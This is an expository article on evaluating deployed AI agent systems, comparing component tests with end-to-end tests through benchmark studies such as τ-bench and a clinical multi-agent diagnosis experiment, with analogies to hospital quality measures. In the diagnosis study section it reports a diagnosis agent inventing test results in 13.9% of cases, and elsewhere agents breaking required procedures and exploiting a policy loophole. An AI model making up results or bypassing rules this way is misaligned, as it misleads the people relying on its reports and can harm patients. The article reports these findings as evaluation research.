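# Component-level and end-to-end evaluation of deployed AI agent systems

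## What can be measured in an agent system

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and keep records. The model works inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness depends on data, on safeguards that block certain actions, and on the people who use or supervise the result. Together, these make up an *agent system*. A *component-level evaluation* tests one part of the system, while an *end-to-end evaluation* tests what the whole system brings about, from the first request to the final result. The two can disagree, and then somebody has to decide which one to act on. Since at least the 1960s, people in medicine have debated a similar choice, whether to judge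 hospitals by the care they give or by how their patients fare.

### A support agent and its parts

For example, a traveller with a basic economy ticket might ask an airline's customer-support agent to change flights. The agent looks up the booking, finds that the airline's policy does not allow changes to basic economy tickets, and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. If the traveller agrees, the agent makes both changes in the reservation database. If the policy does not cover the case, the agent hands the conversation to a member of staff.

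Most of this example comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues. Its airline half has a policy document, 300 invented flights, 2,000 invented reservations, and 13 tools for the agent, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. Some of the rules are enforced in code, and others appear only in the policy text. If the agent tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile, for example, the tool returns an error. But no tool checks the baggage allowance, which varies with membership tier and cabin, so the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for. Testing the model therefore helps a lot in checking whether the system follows the baggage rule, but hardly at all with the payment rule.

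The harness, meaning the software around the model, can matter as much as the model itself. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one harness and 79.8% in another on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents working at a computer's command line. Different teams built the two harnesses, with their own prompts, tool interfaces and retry rules, so the 22-point difference can't be attributed to any single component. Good software around a model is also hard to build. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a business's records, its production software and a client with requirements, and had them deliver a complete customer-service agent. The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference version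 written by experts.

A benchmark score is ambiguous unless the report says what was tested. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each ran inside its own tuned agent, the gap compares two systems, and the better model may have the lower score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, want evaluators to declare which parts of the system they are evaluating, the "candidate boundary", before they report anything. In their motor racing comparison, a test bench measures an engine, while a Formula 1 lap time also reflects the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

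### From one answer to all the customers

For the airline agent there are six places to take a measurement, each covering more ground than the last.

| Measurement | Question | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single answer | Does the model know the relevant facts and rules? | Asked about basic economy tickets, the model answers that they allow no changes |
| One step | Did this part do its job? | The cancellation call carries the right reservation number |
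| The trajectory: all messages, tool calls and observations in one run | Did the system follow the proper procedure? | The traveller agreed before the agent cancelled anything |
| The end state | Did the run leave the records as they should be? | The old reservation is gone, the new one exists, the fee is right |
| The effect on the user | Did this person get what they needed? | The traveller flies on the right day and has no reason to write again |
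| Effects across all users | What difference does the system make overall? | More travellers get their problems solved, and no group gets worse treatment |

A single step can go wrong in several ways. For example, a correctly formed cancellation is still a mistake if nobody asked for it. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioners' guide, recommends separate checks on the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the state that follows, plus a check that the user approved the action.

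The end state needs its own row because an agent's closing message is poor evidence that the task was done. In the example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeds only if the database holds a reservation. τ-bench also checks the database. It scores a run as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the one correct result and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed and 0 otherwise. A run must therefore pass both checks to score 1.

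Grading of this kind is quick and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it is only as reliable as the answer key. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Even a sound key can omit a solution the customer would have preferred. Anthropic describes a run on τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and reached a better solution for the user than the one in the key. The run counted as a failure, and an airline might well agree with that grade.

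Measuring an agent system's effect on users requires real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models playing customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized field experiment in customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where customers could rate each chat from one to five. A rating given at the end of a chat can't reflect what happens later, such as whether a refund arrives. Microsoft's training unit *Define multi-agent success metrics* suggests also counting how often customers come back about the same problem. In its example, an order change appears to complete, but four hours later the customer asks why the order looks the same.

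An airline's agent serves many customers, so one successful run is weak evidence of how it will handle the rest. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore defined pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which they average over tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of their benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Some faults show up only when conversations with different customers are compared. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) warns of agents that demand extra proof of identity from certain groups, in conversations that could each look proper on their own.

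### Structure, process and outcome

In health care, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) sorts these kinds of measurement into structure, process and outcome. *Structure* is the setting, including the facilities, the equipment, the staff's qualifications and how the institution organises its staff. *Process* is what the staff do, including the histories they take, the tests they order and their surgical skill. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

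A hospital changes its structure when it hires "hospitalists", doctors who specialise in treating patients on the wards. Its managers could then measure process, such as how promptly patients get their tests and whether treatment follows guidelines, or outcomes, such as deaths and readmissions. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* (White and Glazier, 2011) reviewed 65 comparisons of hospitalist care with traditional arrangements. Around 70% of the evidence pointed to shorter stays and lower costs, while clinical quality was about the same. These findings are less certain than they sound because the researchers in 37 of the studies did not adjust for known confounders.

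Donabedian thought outcomes were "the ultimate validators" of medical care, but he acknowledged that many things besides care affect them, that some take decades to appear, and that a bad outcome does not show where the deficiency lies. Measures of process show more directly whether doctors are practising properly, but someone has to set the standard, and a standard that suits some patients may not suit others. He noted that fixing a congenitally dislocated hip in a given position was considered good medicine, yet it could cripple Navajo patients who spent much of their time on the floor or in the saddle. Structure is easy to inspect, but its connection to process and outcome is often not well established.

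In the airline's case, structure is the choice of model, the tools and permissions it has, and the number of staff on the hand-off desk. Process is the trajectory, and outcome is whether travellers get where they need to go. The end state is harder to classify. Anthropic calls the final condition of the database the "outcome", which is natural for a software engineer. Donabedian saw an "unbroken chain" in which each end is the means to another, and he classed the intermediate ends as process because they too need validating. By his definition, a correct reservation is still process. It is strongly linked to the outcome for a plane ticket, because nobody boards without one, but the link is weaker for a support ticket that an agent has marked "resolved".

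### Part or whole, process or outcome

Evaluators choose separately whether to test a component or the whole system and whether to examine process or outcome. All four combinations exist, although component tests are commonly treated as tests of process and end-to-end tests as tests of outcome.

Checking that the model picks the cancellation tool and passes it the right reservation number evaluates the process of one component. Process can also be evaluated across the whole system. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) compared full trajectories with the rules the agent was supposed to follow. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, had a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation of procedure. Some of these violations look minor. In one, the agent added $248 and $259 correctly but did not call the calculator, which the rules required. The share of runs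 in which a violation caused harm may be far lower.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) covers the two remaining cases, testing both a whole system and one of its parts by outcomes. For 153 days, the experiment randomly assigned visitors on 100 sites to meet a sales agent called Javo, an agent built on a rival frontier model, or no agent. Comparing revenue per visitor with Javo and with no agent tested the whole system by its outcome for the shop, though a visitor who spends more is not always better off. The two agents had the same chat widget and greeting and differed only in the model, so the researchers could test the model by comparing how many of the visitors who engaged with the chat went on to buy. A part can therefore be tested by its outcome if everything around it stays the same.

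In medicine, too, a process can fail even when one part of it is sound. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb's lining in 60 to 65% of the samples from one kind of operation, when the true figure was 5 to 8%. A doctor there could have reasoned faultlessly from those reports and still treated many women for a condition they did not have, and a reviewer checking the doctor's reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

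### Limits on what a score may support

In *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers state the level of evidence behind every result and that nobody use the result to support a stronger claim about deployment. They distinguish three levels. Model-level evidence shows whether the model knows the relevant medicine and avoids unsupported claims, but it does not cover hand-offs and interruptions. Agent-level evidence shows whether the agent can carry out a task of several steps with retrieval, memory and tools, but it does not cover the burden on the staff who must review the agent's work. Simulated-workflow evidence shows whether the system routes cases, hands them over and recovers from interruptions in a staged episode. None of these levels measures time saved or patients' health.

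In their example, a patient writes that shortness of breath has got worse since a change of medication. A static test of the model might reward a clear explanation. The workflow test checks whether the agent recognised the warning sign and passed the case on with the information a clinician needs, so a one-line acknowledgement and a prompt hand-off can do better on this test than a polished reply.

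To score such decisions they use

$$U = u_{TP}\,TP + u_{TN}\,TN - c_{FN}\,FN - c_{FP}\,FP$$

where *TP* counts the cases the agent rightly escalated, *TN* those it rightly kept, *FN* the escalations it missed and *FP* the needless ones. Each *u* is the credit for a right decision and each *c* the cost of a wrong one. Take 100 messages, ten of which need a clinician, and set the credits to zero. A cautious agent escalates all ten and 30 others; a sparing agent catches eight and escalates five others. If a miss costs 10 and a needless escalation 1, the sparing agent wins, at −25 against −30. Raise the cost of a miss to 20 and it loses, at −45 against −30. The ranking depends on a judgement about harm, so the protocol requires evaluators to declare the costs in advance and have the clinical governance group review them.

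The protocol is a design and has no results yet. It does not show that the three levels would rank real systems differently, or that success in a staged episode predicts anything in a clinic. The reporting rule is still useful, including outside medicine. For example, an airline that has tested only its agent's tool calls has evidence only about those calls.

### What to fix and whether to release

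People who build agents mostly use end-to-end tests to decide whether a version is good enough to release, and component tests to find what to fix. hamel.dev advises treating the agent as a black box first, and looking at individual steps only once it is clear which workflows fail most. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the same pairing for systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them, and adds that separate tests of retrieval and writing can miss bugs in how the two fit together. Critics of relying on end-to-end scores alone object that the scores don't show what caused a result. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers of coding agents who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why. Attribution, or tracing a result to the part that caused it, can then mean rerunning the whole benchmark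 with one piece changed at a time.

This is sensible advice, though it rests more on working experience than on experiments, and in practice the distinction is not always clear. Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, also recommend small behavioural tests as a safety net for changing a prompt or switching to a new model. Their example suite runs in under five seconds. A team that ships a new model because those tests passed has based its release decision on component tests, whatever its official policy. Teams are tempted to do this because end-to-end evaluation is slow. A single coding task can take hours to run end to end, according to Gorinova and colleagues, and the sales experiment took five months. In a live trial, a bad version also affects real customers while the data come in.

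A system can fail even when each of its components passes its tests. In a Microsoft teaching scenario with invented numbers, 14 specialised agents each pass their own tests, but 18% of complex customer interactions still go wrong. For example, a customer who returns one item and upgrades the shipping on another receives a refund figure that ignores the cost of the upgrade. Similar errors can occur when a customer deals with two departments of the same company.

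Whether a component test can settle a release decision by itself depends on how closely changes in its results have tracked changes in the outcome of interest. Suppose the airline's supplier updates the model, and the new version passes every policy question and tool-call check that the old one passed. The airline may be able to switch overnight, or it may need a month of randomized traffic first. Medical researchers face the same choice with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes such as survival. They can trust a surrogate only to the extent that changes in it have gone with changes in the outcome, and an airline that skips the trial is assuming that its tool-call checks meet the same condition.

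## How component performance adds up to system performance

The simplest way to predict a system's score from the scores of its parts is to multiply them. Suppose the airline's agent takes twenty steps to rebook a traveller. Each step succeeds 98% of the time, the failures are unrelated, and a single failure ruins the job. The agent then succeeds in $0.98^{20}$ of cases, or 67%. For $n$ steps with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ each,

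$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

The result depends on $n\varepsilon$, the average number of errors per run, which is 0.4 here. Longer jobs therefore need more reliable steps to succeed as often. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a job of 34 steps fails about half the time.

The airline can prevent errors or repair them. Raising the accuracy of every step from 98% to 99% increases the agent's overall success rate from 66.8% to 82%. Leaving the steps at 98% and adding a checker that catches and repairs 80% of the errors increases it to 92%, because only 0.4% of steps then end in an unrepaired error. Perfecting just one of the twenty steps increases it only to 68.1%, a difference that a test on a few hundred conversations would probably miss.

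The 92% success rate holds only if the checker never spoils a correct step. If it spoils 1% of correct steps, success falls to 76%. At about 1.6%, the airline would do just as well without the checker.

### Errors that agents repair

Agents recover from many of their own errors, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps can greatly underestimate how often the whole system succeeds. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find, set up and run. In one task, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene), a run took 24 tool calls on average, and about 12% of the calls returned an error. If every call had to succeed, about 5% of runs would have finished. Instead, 89% finished in time, and on average those runs closed 84% of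 the gap between the language model's unaided score and the specialist's.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Failed tool calls appeared in the logs of 90% of the unsuccessful runs, but also in those of 84% of the successful ones.

A failed tool call is easy to repair because it returns an error message, but a well-formed call that cancels the wrong reservation returns a confirmation, so nothing signals the mistake. Calculating the success rate of a chain of steps therefore requires the rate of errors that remain uncorrected at the end of the run, which tests of single steps don't measure.

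Telling an agent to check its work seems to do little about the silent errors. Wiedmann and colleagues tried four levels of instruction, from no mention of checking to an order not to submit without convincing evidence. The share of runs that compared the answer with reference data rose only from 19% at the weakest level to 22% at the strongest. About three quarters of runs checked only the format.

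Giving the agents a tool that scored their current answer against the true solution had a much larger effect. The share that checked against reference data roughly tripled. One model went from closing 82% of the gap to 92%, and another from 86% to 89%. An airline has no true solution to score against, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what it would see.

### When failures are related

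Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, even exact step scores are compatible with a wide range of success rates for the whole system. If each of the twenty steps fails 2% of the time and no two ever fail in the same run, the agent succeeds in 60% of runs. If all the failures fall in the same runs, it succeeds in 98%.

Failures tend to cluster on hard cases. GPT-4o had a 61% success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks. If attempts at a task were independent, it would succeed on all eight attempts about 2% of the time. The measured rate was 25%, because it succeeded consistently on some tasks.

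Clustering helps a chain of steps, but it weakens a set of checkers. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors miss 1% together only if their misses are unrelated. If each misses a share $m$ of errors and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors ($m = 0.1$) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of errors, compared with 1% if they were independent. Adding a second checker built on the same model, with the same policy text in its prompt, may therefore help much less than multiplying the miss rates would imply.

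Agents built on language models from different developers can make the same mistake. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to answer 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy and could use AstroSage-8B, a specialist model that answered 67% of them correctly. The agent's own language model could answer 97% without help, so the agent should have ignored the specialist. Instead, it used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and the average score was 69%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Step-3.7-Flash, from two other developers, each scored 68% in the same set-up.

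The researchers repeated the test with questions from medical licensing exams, where the specialist scored 42% and the language model alone scored 94%. All 180 runs used the specialist's answers, and the best valid run scored 49%. Because every run made the same choice, a second agent of the same kind, or a vote among several, would have given little protection. Some prompts described how to run the specialist, which agents may have taken as an instruction to use it, but agents without that description nearly always used it too.

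### A team built from the best components

If component scores add up, a team made of the best components should be among the best teams. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the records of 2,400 patients who came to a hospital's emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

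The researchers split the work of diagnosis into three tasks:

- *Gathering*: deciding which physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans to request.
- *Interpretation*: marking each laboratory value as high, normal or low.
- *Diagnosis*: ranking the conditions that could explain the findings.

They kept 20 cases for writing prompts, used 1,190 to choose components and held back the other 1,190 for the final test. To choose the components, they had eight language models each do all three tasks alone. GPT-4o scored highest at gathering, measured as the share of guideline-recommended kinds of test that a model requested, divided by the number of tests it ordered. This measure favored models that ordered fewer tests, but only models that requested more than half of the recommended kinds were eligible. GPT-4.1 was best at interpretation, with 85.4% of laboratory values right, and Gemini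 2.0 Flash was best at diagnosis, with 78% of cases right.

The final test compared 8 single agents with 26 teams of three, including the team of winners. The team of winners put the right condition first in 67.7% of cases and the best team did so in 77.4%, a difference of 9.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 12.4). The team of winners beat only two of the other 25 teams, although it read laboratory values more accurately than most of them and ordered cheaper tests. The best team had nearly the same members in opposite roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered the information and read the laboratory values, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

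In the team of winners, the handoff from gathering to diagnosis often failed. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before it had the essential information, especially scans in cases of pancreatitis. Bedi and colleagues found such gaps in 7.1% of the team's cases, against 1.9% for the best team. Cases moved through the software in one direction, so the diagnosis agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could not request more information. It still tried to order tests in 165 cases, and it invented test results in 165 cases, or 13.9% of the total. The best team invented results in five cases, or 0.4%. Invented results accounted for 81 of the 174 cases that the best team got right and the team of winners got wrong, and missing information accounted for another 63.

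### Bad chemistry or bad selection

The scores in Bedi and colleagues' appendix suggest that the selection tests picked the wrong components. This is a simpler explanation than the one they give, which is that the individual components were sound but the system had "fundamental agent compatibility issues."

Working alone on the development cases, GPT-4o covered 64% of the recommended kinds of test. As the gatherer in a team it covered about 46%, which would have disqualified it under the researchers' own rule. All seven teams with GPT-4o as gatherer scored between 67% and 72%. Replacing only the gatherer in the team of winners raised its score to 73.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to 72.8% with Llama 3.3. Coverage per test, the measure used to select GPT-4o, had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy across all the systems (−0.06).

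The choice of diagnostician had a different flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned its 78% on cases for which it had gathered the information itself, so the score mixed two skills, and the researchers hadn't tested it on another agent's notes. Four of the teams make it possible to separate the skills:

| | GPT-4o diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o gathers** | 71.0% | 67.7% |
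| **Gemini 2.0 Flash gathers** | 77.3% | 75.9% |

These teams also used different agents to read the laboratory values, but in the study, swapping only that agent always changed scores by less than two points.

With either partner, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the better gatherer and GPT-4o was the better diagnostician. The selection procedure had assigned them the opposite roles. The table also suggests that the effects of the two roles combined fairly predictably. If the effects were additive, GPT-4o's advantage at diagnosis would be the same in both rows. It was 3.4 points in one row and 1.4 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,190 cases.

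The researchers also suspected that models from different families communicate badly. Teams of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, against 74.8% for teams in which two members used the same model. But four of the six three-model teams had GPT-4o as the gatherer. The other two scored 73.2% and 72.8%, both above the group's median, so the evidence for poor communication between families is weak.

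The headline gap also needs correcting, because 77.4% is the highest of 26 scores on the same test cases, and the highest score in a large group is usually partly luck. Measured against the median of the other 25 teams, 73.2%, the gap is 5.5 points, which is still a poor result for a team of supposed winners.

o3-mini came last as a single agent, so anyone choosing components by their solo scores would have rejected it first. It ordered almost no tests and got 63% of the cases right from little more than the patient's history. But a team of three copies did order tests and scored 77.0%, third among all the systems.

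The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the patients all came from one hospital and had one of four conditions. Current models may invent results less often. But a team using newer models can still make the selection mistake of choosing a diagnostician by a score that partly reflects its skill at gathering information. Invented results would also be a serious problem at a much lower rate, because a case counts as a success for diagnostic accuracy whenever the top diagnosis is right, even if the agent made up a scan to support it.

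### Settings that change each other's effects

A newer and much larger experiment shows what happens when the settings of one agent vary together. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of the configuration:

- how much the agent knew about the specialist model, from nothing to a full recipe for the task
- whether it wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps
- how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer
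- whether it had 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- which of three Qwen models it used

They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of the four tasks. Further runs with other models and with the checking tool brought the total to 18,240.

On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model, information had the largest effect. Going from the worst to the best level of information changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs. The choice of model changed it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread, and the time limit by less than 0.3 times. Asking the agent to check its work had the smallest effect on every task.

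This ranking depends partly on the range of options the researchers tried. A full recipe gives a lot of help, and the three language models belong to one family. With Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect and information had the second largest.

The effect of extra time also depended on what the agent knew about the specialist. One task was to estimate the redshifts of galaxies, a measure related to their distance, from images. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and below 0 for estimates worse than always guessing the average redshift. With no information about the specialist, raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71. When the agent knew how to load and call the specialist, the same extra time raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full recipe, the average was 0.75 at every time limit.

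The evidence for some other interactions is weaker. Across the three tasks, extra time appeared to lower the small model's average score and raise the large model's. But some weak runs received a score only because longer limits let them finish. The small model's decline disappeared when the researchers compared only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit.

More information can also lower accuracy. On the astronomy questions, providing the full recipe for running the weaker specialist reduced it from about 71% to 62%. Fewer tool calls and errors may not improve the result either. Claude Sonnet 5 made less than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model and about a fifth as many tool-call errors, but it closed 83% of the gap to the specialist, while Qwen closed 87%.

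Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt at the three tasks, and 61% among all finished runs. In 42% of configurations across all four tasks, some of the five runs finished and others ran out of time.

A single run is therefore a weak basis for choosing between configurations. If $r$ is the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations, the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of

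$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

One run has a reliability of $r = 0.46$, and five runs reach 0.81, just above the usual threshold of 0.8. The number of runs needed to reach that threshold ranged from about four for the promoters to about seven for the galaxies.

### Models in different harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by Kapoor and colleagues, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. On a set of website tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in the SeeAct harness, so the ranking of models depended on the harness. In 21 of 36 comparisons, giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not raise accuracy.

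The researchers could afford to run most configurations only once, so small differences on the leaderboard are unreliable. A harness built for CORE-Bench beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. If each harness were equally likely to win a comparison, the specialised one would win at least 9 about 7% of the time. On a set of software repairs, the specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons, and the chance of it winning at least 11 under the same assumption is about 0.3%.

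The leaderboard's clearest reversal came in December 2025. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an update from the project, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark in the leaderboard's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The older Opus 4.1 scored higher in the leaderboard's harness (51%) than in Claude Code (42%). A company that compared the two models only in the leaderboard's harness would have kept the older one.

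*CORE-Bench Hard*, the results page, lists one run for each of these scores, and the percentages correspond to a set of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's four-task advantage with the leaderboard's harness might be luck, but that is a much less likely explanation for Opus 4.5's sixteen-task gain in Claude Code. The team had assumed a "loose coupling" between models and harnesses, which would have let it judge each separately. To explain why that assumption failed, it guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that the older harness's detailed instructions may hold back stronger models.

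The average effect may be smaller than these reversals suggest. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. No harness was best throughout. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores, and the choice of model and variation between repeated runs accounted for the rest.

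The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model, but it limits the claim to models of comparable frontier capability. When models are nearly equal, the choice among them can't explain much of the variation in performance.

### When component scores combine predictably

Evaluators can multiply component scores without assuming independence if they measure the right scores. For the three medical tasks, with $G$, $I$ and $D$ standing for success at gathering, interpretation and diagnosis,

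$$P(G, I, D) = P(G)\;P(I \mid G)\;P(D \mid G, I)$$

The last term is the chance of a good diagnosis *given* what the other two agents passed on. A component test usually measures the chance of a good diagnosis on inputs that the evaluator supplied or the component produced itself. The two numbers match only if the test inputs resemble the real ones.

Components can be tested on realistic inputs without testing every possible team. Eight models in three roles make 512 teams, too many for most groups to test. But Bedi and colleagues could have saved GPT-4o's notes on the development cases and given the same notes to all eight diagnosticians. Those eight short runs would probably have shown that Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to invent results when the notes were sparse.

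The mix of tasks also has to be realistic, because an agent that does well on one company's mix of requests may do badly on another's. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an analysis by Srinivasan in which the choice of agent explained less than 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the match between agent and task explained 7 to 23%.

Component scores also predict system performance better when the interface between components is stable, so that changing one component doesn't alter what the next receives. Software can enforce some of this stability. In the medical system, a rule could have stopped the gatherer from closing a case without a scan, or the diagnosis agent could have been allowed to send a case back. Either change would have kept the diagnosis agent's inputs closer to those it had handled well alone. The airline's payment tool already works this way, whichever model makes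 the request.

The remaining condition is weak interaction, meaning that a better component helps by about the same amount regardless of the rest of the system. A team can check this by testing the old and new versions of a component in two settings and comparing the gains. On CORE-Bench, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised the score by 36 points in Claude Code but lowered it by 9 in the leaderboard's harness, so the change in one harness did not predict the change in the other.

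*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports a milder case. It tested six agent systems on 555 business tasks, three times each, with a language model playing the user. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with Claude Haiku 5.5 in that role changed each agent's average success by between −0.1 and +2.0 points. An evaluator could therefore have predicted each agent's new average quite well from its old one.

Results on single tasks were less predictable. Replacing the simulated user changed 7% to 14% of individual verdicts, although repeating the test with the same simulated user also changed 5% to 10%. The agents' token use, which drives their cost, changed by between −14% and +37%. The interaction was therefore weak for average success and much stronger for cost.

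A component is harder to test realistically when it holds a conversation. The airline can replay last month's messages to a new model and grade its first reply. But if that reply differs from the old model's, the customer's next recorded message may no longer make sense. Saved inputs work well for testing a one-way handoff between agents, but a long exchange requires a real or simulated customer who can respond to what the new model writes.

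## Correct steps and good results

Evaluators check for the right steps because they expect them to produce good results, but either can occur without the other. A doctor can follow the guidelines and the patient may still die, and an airline's agent can record the right reservation in the database without first asking the traveller to agree to the change.

Much of the evidence on how closely correct steps correlate with good results comes from hospitals. Since 2004, nearly all US acute-care hospitals have reported how often they give certain recommended treatments, so researchers can compare those rates with death rates.

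### Process scores and death rates

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared 962 hospitals on their treatment of heart attacks in 2002 and 2003. The process measures covered the use of aspirin and other heart drugs, advice on quitting smoking, and the time hospitals took to restore blood flow to the heart. The outcome was the share of patients aged 66 or over who died within 30 days, adjusted for patients' risk. Hospitals that did well on one drug measure tended to do well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.40. But the process measures together explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

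*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) summarises a larger comparison that Werner and Bradlow published in 2006. It covered 3,657 hospitals and ten measures for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile on a process measure had 30-day death rates 0.6 percentage points lower than those at the 25th percentile. Hospitals with high scores on all five heart-attack measures had rates 1.1 points lower than those with low scores on all five. For heart failure, the gaps were 0.1 points or less.

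The Commonwealth Fund (2007) reports another analysis of the same national measures, in which Harvard researchers found 7 to 15% lower odds of death at high-scoring hospitals. If 10% of patients die at a low-scoring hospital, those odds imply a death rate of 8.6 to 9.4% at a high-scoring one. The gap of 0.6 to 1.4 points is about the same size as Werner and Bradlow's gaps for heart attacks, although the reduction in odds sounds more favourable. One fewer death per hundred patients matters, but a difference of that size is a poor guide to which of two hospitals is safer.

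The Dutch results are weaker still. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) tested 204 pairings of a structure or process measure with an outcome, using public reports on breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement from about 78 hospitals a year between 2011 and 2018. Only 27 pairings were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about ten. In 11 of the 27, hospitals with better scores had worse outcomes. Among the measures with the strongest clinical evidence, 12 of 106 pairings were significant, with better scores linked to better outcomes in six and worse outcomes in the other six.

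The Dutch study included too few hospitals to reliably detect weak relationships. It had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a relationship that explained 9% of the variation in outcomes, so it would often have missed one that explained only 6%, the American figure.

### Why a proven treatment explains so little

None of these studies shows that the treatments don't work. A clinical trial changes one treatment and keeps everything else as equal as possible, whereas a comparison of hospitals also picks up differences in patients, staff, equipment and record-keeping. If use of a treatment is unrelated to those other differences, the share of the variation in death rates that it explains is

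$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

where $x$ is the share of eligible patients a hospital treats, $m$ is its death rate, and $b$ is the effect of the treatment on a patient's risk of death.

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 8%, so $b$ is 2 points. Hospitals give it to 90% of eligible patients on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. These differences in use produce a standard deviation of 0.1 points in hospitals' death rates. If the overall standard deviation of death rates is 2 points, differences in use explain $(0.1/2)^2$, or 0.25%, of the variance. But a hospital would prevent one death for every 50 extra patients it treated.

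A process that trials have shown to work is therefore worth measuring, even if the score hardly separates good hospitals from bad ones. A manager can use the score to find patients who missed a useful drug. Werner and colleagues say their findings should not undermine the reporting of process measures, and they call for a broader set of measures that includes structure and outcomes. Salampessy and colleagues also consider process measures valuable to a hospital's own managers, but unsuitable for telling the public which hospitals have better outcomes.

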